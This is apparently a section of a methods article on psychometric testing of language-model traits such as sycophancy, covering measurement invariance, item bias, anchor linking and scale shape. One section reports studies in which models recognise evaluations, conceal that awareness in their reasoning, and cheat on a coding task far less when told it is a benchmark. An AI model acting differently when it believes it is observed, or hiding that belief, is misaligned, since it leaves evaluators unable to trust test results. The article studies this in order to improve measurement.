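The paper's worked example is less convincing. For the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", the loading on openness was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so openness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. But these are standardized loadings, which also depend on how much respondents differ in the trait. If the variance in openness across runs were about an eighth of the variance across people, an invariant item would show the same drop. Such a small variance is quite possible, since all 100 runs came from one model. The analysis also left out 18 of the 60 items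 because GPT-4's answer to each of them was the same in every run.

The position paper recommends defining traits by how models differ, then writing and calibrating items to measure them. These traits might not include anxiety or trust, and some might have no human counterpart. The paper acknowledges that researchers first have to decide what counts as one respondent and what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many descend from a few base models, and the population changes quickly. Items written for models may still not be valid, as Contreras's results showed.

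Bai and colleagues defend the use of human questionnaires in research that uses models to simulate people. This research aims to reproduce human answers, so the simulated respondents should take the same test as the real ones. A questionnaire about disclaimers would not help predict how a group of employees will answer a survey. For this purpose, researchers can check the simulated answers against real ones without deciding whether the model has a personality.

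The choice is harder when researchers want to compare a model's own disposition with people's. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original human items did not describe language models adequately, but that versions adapted for models could. For example, the item "Start conversations" might become "Ask the user follow-up questions". But an adapted item has no human norms, so researchers would have to give it to people as well and test its invariance again.

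Without invariance, researchers can still compare people's answers with a model's. For example, GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings than people did to the items on sadistic cruelty, and a developer may want to know why. But without invariance, those ratings don't support the claim that the model has more of the trait of sadism than people do.

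## Comparing scores across model sizes and versions

Invariance matters just as much when researchers compare models only with each other rather than with people. In a graph of sycophancy against model size, each size is a group. Anyone who reads a falling curve as a decline in sycophancy assumes that all the models answered the same items, reached their answers by the same process, and can be measured on the same scale.

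Researchers can give every model the same items, but they can't make sure the items work the same way in each one. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another. They also count a model's tools, memory and interface among the conditions of measurement. By that standard, a new version that adds web search is tested under different conditions from its predecessor.

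### A false trend from three items

Psychometricians look for such changes one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if respondents with the same trait value have different response probabilities in two groups:

P(xᵢ = 1 | θ, old) ≠ P(xᵢ = 1 | θ, new)

A difference in raw answers isn't enough to show differential item functioning (DIF), because the groups may also differ in the latent trait θ. DIF is uniform if only the item's location b differs between groups, and non-uniform if its discrimination a differs. Non-uniform DIF makes the two groups' curves cross, so the item can favor one group at low trait levels and the other at high levels.

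Suppose ten sycophancy items all have a location b of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and "success" again means giving in to a mistaken user. An older and a newer language model both have θ = 0, but for the newer one, three of the items have shifted to a location of 2. This is a shift of two logits, the unit of the log odds ln(P/(1 − P)), which the latent-trait model uses for both θ and b.

| | Older model | Newer model |
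|---|---|---|
| Chance of giving in on each of the seven unshifted items | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of giving in on each of the three shifted items | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Expected total | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| θ estimated from all ten items | 0 | −0.47 |
| θ estimated from the seven unshifted items | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who assumes the items haven't changed solves for the θ at which ten items at location 0 give an expected total of 3.86, and gets −0.47. The newer model therefore seems almost half a logit less sycophantic, although both models have the same trait value.

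A longer test makes the false drop more convincing. With ten items, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.9, so the false drop would be indistinguishable from noise. With 1,000 items, 30% of them shifted in the same way, the standard error is about 0.09, and the false drop is five times the standard error.

### Anchors and linking

To separate a change in the trait from a change in the items, researchers need anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups. In the example, any of the seven unshifted items could serve as an anchor. Linking uses the anchors to put both groups' trait values on one scale.

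If researchers calibrate the items separately for each group, each calibration has its own origin and unit. One common method finds the two numbers A and B that convert the new scale to the old one:

θ(old scale) = A × θ(new scale) + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' locations on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new scale. B is the shift that then makes the average locations agree. Suppose three anchors lie at −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and at −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 on the new one. The new standard deviation is twice the old one, so A = 0.5. The old average is 0 and the new one is 0.5, so B = 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. A model that scores 1.5 on the new scale therefore scores 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.25 = 0.5 on the old one.

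Linking also lets researchers give different items to models of very different ability. Small models could answer easy and medium items while large models answer medium and hard ones, with the medium items as anchors. DIF in those anchors biases every comparison between the two groups. An analysis that fits one set of item parameters to all models at once assumes that no item has DIF, as Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge for their own method.

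### Testing two versions step by step

If every item has a discrimination of 1, the log odds of giving in on item i are θ − bᵢ. The change from the old version to the new one is then

dᵢ = (θ_new − θ_old) − (bᵢ,new − bᵢ,old)

The first bracket is the same for all items and the second is the item's own shift. A test for DIF separates them as follows:

1. The researcher gives both versions the same items in fresh chats, with the same wording, option orders, sampling settings and judge, and repeats each item, for example 200 times.
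2. For each item, the researcher converts the two proportions to log odds and subtracts the old value from the new one. In the example, this gives 0 for seven items and −2 for three.
3. The average of dᵢ over the anchors is the estimated change in the trait.
4. The researcher subtracts that average from dᵢ for each remaining item and compares the result with its standard error, using a correction for the number of items tested.
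5. The researcher estimates the change in the trait again, either without the flagged items or with separate locations for the two versions, and reports it next to the uncorrected figure.

With 200 runs per version, dᵢ has a standard error of about 0.20 for the seven unshifted items and 0.26 for the others, so a shift of two logits is easy to detect. The method fails for an item that a version answers the same way in all 200 runs, because the log odds are then infinite. This happens with almost every item at temperature zero.

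Repeated runs of two models show only that those two models respond differently to an item. The word-rating experiment found that each model responds to particular items in its own stable way, so some differences will appear between any two models. Showing that an item works differently in small models than in large ones requires many models of each size, preferably from different families.

### Choosing anchors when none is known to be safe

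The anchors can't be identified from the answers alone. The table above would look the same if the newer model's trait had fallen to −2, the three "shifted" items had not moved, and the other seven had moved two logits in the opposite direction. The data show how items shift relative to one another, but which items count as unmoved depends on the choice of anchors.

Treating all ten items as anchors gives an average change of −0.6 logits. The seven sound items then appear to have shifted by 0.6, about three standard errors, and the other three by 1.4, so the test flags every item. Psychometricians often deal with this by purification, in which they drop the items that deviate most, recalculate the average and repeat until the rest agree. Here, this removes the three shifted items, and the remaining seven correctly show no change in the trait.

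Purification assumes that most items are sound. If six of the ten items had shifted by −2 logits, the average change would be −1.2, and the four sound items would deviate from it the most. Purification would remove those four, and the remaining six would show a two-logit drop in sycophancy. No statistical test could detect a shift that all ten items shared, as with the desirability bias in the extraversion example.

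Researchers therefore need reasons for trusting an anchor that don't come from the answers being compared. They could choose anchors in advance from newly written items that even the smallest model understands, that models rarely refuse, and that don't resemble a test. Rubrics that rate how demanding each item is could help with this choice. Repeating the analysis with each item as the only anchor is also useful. In the example, seven of the ten analyses would show no change and three would show a drop of two logits, a disagreement between items that a single average would hide.

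### Why the same item can work differently

Small models may not understand an item. Suppose models of every size give in to a mistaken user 20% of the time when they understand the conversation, and choose between two options at random when they don't.

| Share of items understood | Observed rate of giving in | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 60% | 32% | −0.75 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 |

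Measured sycophancy falls by more than half, although the disposition stays the same. If the true rate were 80%, the observed rate would instead rise from 56% to 80%. Random answers pull scores toward the middle of the scale, so better comprehension alone can make dispositions look stronger in larger models. Serapio-García and colleagues found low reliability in some smaller models, which is consistent with this, but response bias could also contribute. That bias fell only slightly with size in the 56-model study.

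Researchers can roughly estimate how often a model guesses by including an answer option that no model should choose. If a model picks that option on 20% of three-option items and guesses evenly among the options, it is guessing on about 60% of the items. Researchers can then correct the score or leave out models that guess too often.

Memorized items distort a trend if only the newer model was trained on them. To check for this, researchers can write a counterpart to each published item after the newer model's training ends, and give both items to both versions. If the rate of giving in falls from 50% in the older version to 12% in the newer one on the published items, but stays at 50% on the counterparts, the newer model has probably memorized the published items.

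Researchers also have to decide how to score refusals. Suppose an older model accepts 50 of 100 gambles and declines the rest, while a newer one accepts 35, declines 35 and refuses to answer 30. If refusals are left out, both models have an acceptance rate of 50%. If refusals count as declining, the newer model's rate is 35%. Neither rule is right for every purpose, so researchers should report the refusal rate separately. DIF is especially likely if the refusals are concentrated in a few topics, such as medical risks.

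Ceiling effects distort a trend even when no item has changed. On an item with a location of 0, a rise in θ from 0 to 2 increases the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.88, but a rise from 3 to 5 increases it only from 0.95 to 0.99. A curve of average scores would therefore flatten while the trait kept rising. An item response model accounts for this flattening, but it can't replace the missing information. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Efficiency* explains that an item a model passes 99% of the time reveals almost nothing about the model's level. About 25 such items provide as much information as one item that the model passes half the time.

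### Models that suspect a test

A newer model may also answer differently because it recognizes the test. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more socially desirable answers to Big Five questions when they saw enough of the questions to infer that they were taking a personality test. The effect tended to be stronger in more recent models.

Models now very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests models before their release, published recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

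A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how often it recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But the newer model disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A researcher who discarded every run in which the model mentioned being tested would therefore discard fewer runs from the newer model, even though it recognized more of the tests.

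A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a comparison only if it changes the answers more in one version than in the other. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring this. An investigator examines a model's internal states for each transcript, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the share of transcripts with a high score was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. It criticizes Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about the direction and size of the effect on behavior, and researchers would need both to correct a trend in scores.

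*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) directly compared two versions in a small experiment, using a programming environment that tempts a model to cheat. Half of the comparison used the original prompt, and the other half added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Version | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change in log odds |
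|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −1.92 |

The newer version's log odds of cheating are 0.9 lower than the older version's without the added line and 2.7 lower with it, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on one sentence in the prompt. The post describes its results as very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a different task, an ordinary benchmark problem with exploitable flaws, so a trend based only on obvious temptations could exaggerate how much cheating has declined.

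However, telling a model that it is being tested doesn't always change its behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling the agents that they were under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective of the evaluation and telling them an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

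Two versions could be equally likely to classify a prompt as a test and still answer differently because they infer different purposes for the test. It is therefore sensible to measure this classification separately from the disposition being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested four models for sabotage of safety research and also examined their propensity and ability to distinguish evaluations from deployment. Researchers comparing versions could also present each item with and without cues about the test and its purpose. If the difference between versions changes with the cues, a single trend line is misleading.

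### DIF between languages

A search of recent preprints found no invariance test of a disposition measure across model sizes, training checkpoints or versions. Some results described earlier are indirectly relevant, such as the finding that correlations between questionnaire scales change with model size, but they don't come from tests of individual items.

The closest test of items concerns abilities and languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave translated benchmarks to instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. For MGSM, 102 models answered 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and for Global MMLU, 103 models answered 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The researchers fitted item response models separately for each language, and for Global MMLU also for each of six subject areas.

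Dhar and colleagues chose the anchor items from the data because nobody knew which items translation would leave unchanged. They ranked the items by difficulty in each language and chose the quarter whose ranks varied least across languages. They used these anchors to put each language on the English scale, then tested every other item for a remaining shift in difficulty, limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

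On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items had shifted relative to English, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. On MMLU, the average was 31.8%, ranging from 21% to 69%. Among the flagged items, the shift changed the probability of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points at the item's own difficulty, or about two logits. The shifts in the invented sycophancy example are therefore realistic in size, at least for translated ability items.

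The choice of anchors limits what these percentages can show. In Swahili, 69% of the tested MMLU items shifted, or about half of all items including the anchors. With so many shifts, the anchors themselves may not be sound. Choosing anchors by how stable their ranks are may also favor very easy and very hard items, because items near either end of a ranking have less room to move. It is hard to estimate the difficulty of such items precisely.

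Discrimination varied even more between languages than difficulty did. Under the two-parameter model on MGSM, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on an index from 0 to 1. Dhar and colleagues found no anchors with stable discrimination, so they tested only for uniform DIF.

DIF distorted the model rankings less. When the researchers selected half of the items using Rasch parameters from one language, the models' scores on those items in another language correlated with their full-benchmark scores in that language at 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. This is reassuring for comparisons in which all models take the same translation. Comparing small and large models is riskier, because the groups that may respond differently to an item are the models being ranked.

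The nearest evidence for dispositions comes from a political questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the 62 items of the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, using both the official wording and a paraphrase made by translating each version into German and back. The answers to the two wordings correlated at 0.79 to 0.97 across models and languages. The models' political positions differed between languages with both wordings, but the wording affected the size of the differences and sometimes their direction.

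The high correlations are consistent with this, because a shift that affects all answers equally doesn't change a correlation. The study can't show whether the items work differently in another language or the model really expresses different politics in it. Separating these explanations would require anchors, as comparing versions does.

### Linking 38 benchmarks

Researchers have made more progress in putting capabilities on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. No single benchmark can cover the whole range of capability. For example, GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score close to zero on the hardest mathematics problems, while recent models all get nearly everything right on old tests of common sense.

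The method treats each benchmark like one item in a two-parameter model:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale, so the researchers excluded any model with scores on three or fewer. To fix the scale, they set the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On this scale, the estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5.

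This linking assumes that each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for every model. The paper's results show exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These patterns look like DIF between developers. Changing the mix of benchmarks would therefore favor some companies' models over others, even if no model changed.

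Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They therefore couldn't test questions for DIF, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. They also suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models still score near zero. The same method could link tests of sycophancy or risk aversion if enough models had taken several of them and the tests measured one disposition. Tests can easily fail to meet the second condition, as the five instruments for models' preferences showed.

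### Whether the shape of a curve means anything

Even perfect linking leaves open the shape of the curve relating θ to model size. Suppose θ rises by one logit with every tenfold increase in parameters. The table shows four models on three scales that all rank them in the same order.

| Parameters | θ | e^θ | σ(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
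| 1,000 billion | 3 | 20.1 | 0.95 |

The trait rises in a straight line against the logarithm of model size on the first scale, accelerates on the second and levels off on the third. Changing the origin or multiplying every value by a constant keeps a straight line straight, but stretching one part of the scale more than another bends it. A claim that a trait grows linearly, accelerates or plateaus therefore requires an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts of the trait.

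Ho and colleagues' results contain a real example. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers also found that capability predicts a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long people need for them:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

A capability gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so a gain of 1.65 units over three years multiplies it by about 440. The same progress can therefore look steady on the capability scale and explosive when measured by time horizon. The finding that progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, also depends on the scale, because stretching its lower part could remove the acceleration. The method for detecting such changes gave false positives in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

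The psychologist Joel Michell has long objected that psychologists treat their scores as interval measurements without testing whether the attributes are quantities. One person or model might be more sycophantic than another without there being any amount by which they differ. A curve fitted to scores for such an attribute would only describe how the numbers were assigned.

Defenders of the Rasch model reply that it can be tested. Under the model, the difference in log odds between two respondents is the same on every item. If one language model succeeds on an item 73% of the time and another 50%, they are one logit apart. On a harder item, their rates might be 27% and 12%, again one logit apart. If this holds for all items, the data have the additive structure expected of a quantity, and the logit is a natural unit. The reply draws on work by Duncan Luce and John Tukey, who showed in 1964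 how to derive interval measurement from the order of observations under certain conditions.

The reply is hard to apply to language models. In most of Dhar and colleagues' analyses, models with varying discriminations fitted better than the Rasch model, so the gap between two respondents was not constant across items. Even a perfect fit wouldn't settle the unit. Writing ξ for e^θ and δ for e^b turns the Rasch model into

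P = ξ / (ξ + δ)

The model written in ξ uses ratios where the model written in θ uses differences, but the two make the same predictions. No set of answers can therefore determine whether θ or ξ measures the amount of the trait, even though a trait that grows linearly in θ grows exponentially in ξ.

Michell noted a paradox in the Rasch model. Its unit comes from the randomness in the answers, so without randomness it could only rank test-takers, not measure the distances between them. With language models, researchers can adjust this randomness. If a model answers with a single word and doesn't reason first, its log odds are inversely proportional to the temperature. Two models that are one logit apart at temperature 1 are two logits apart at 0.5, and at temperature zero the items' response curves become steps. Training can have a similar effect if it makes a newer version's answers more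 or less decisive. Before fitting a scaling curve, researchers should therefore use the same temperature for every model and check that the items' discriminations are stable.

A developer who wants to predict a larger model's behavior may not need θ. The developer can directly extrapolate the share of mistaken users a model gives in to, which has a clear unit, and check the prediction when the larger model is ready. This forecast applies only to users and questions like those in the test.
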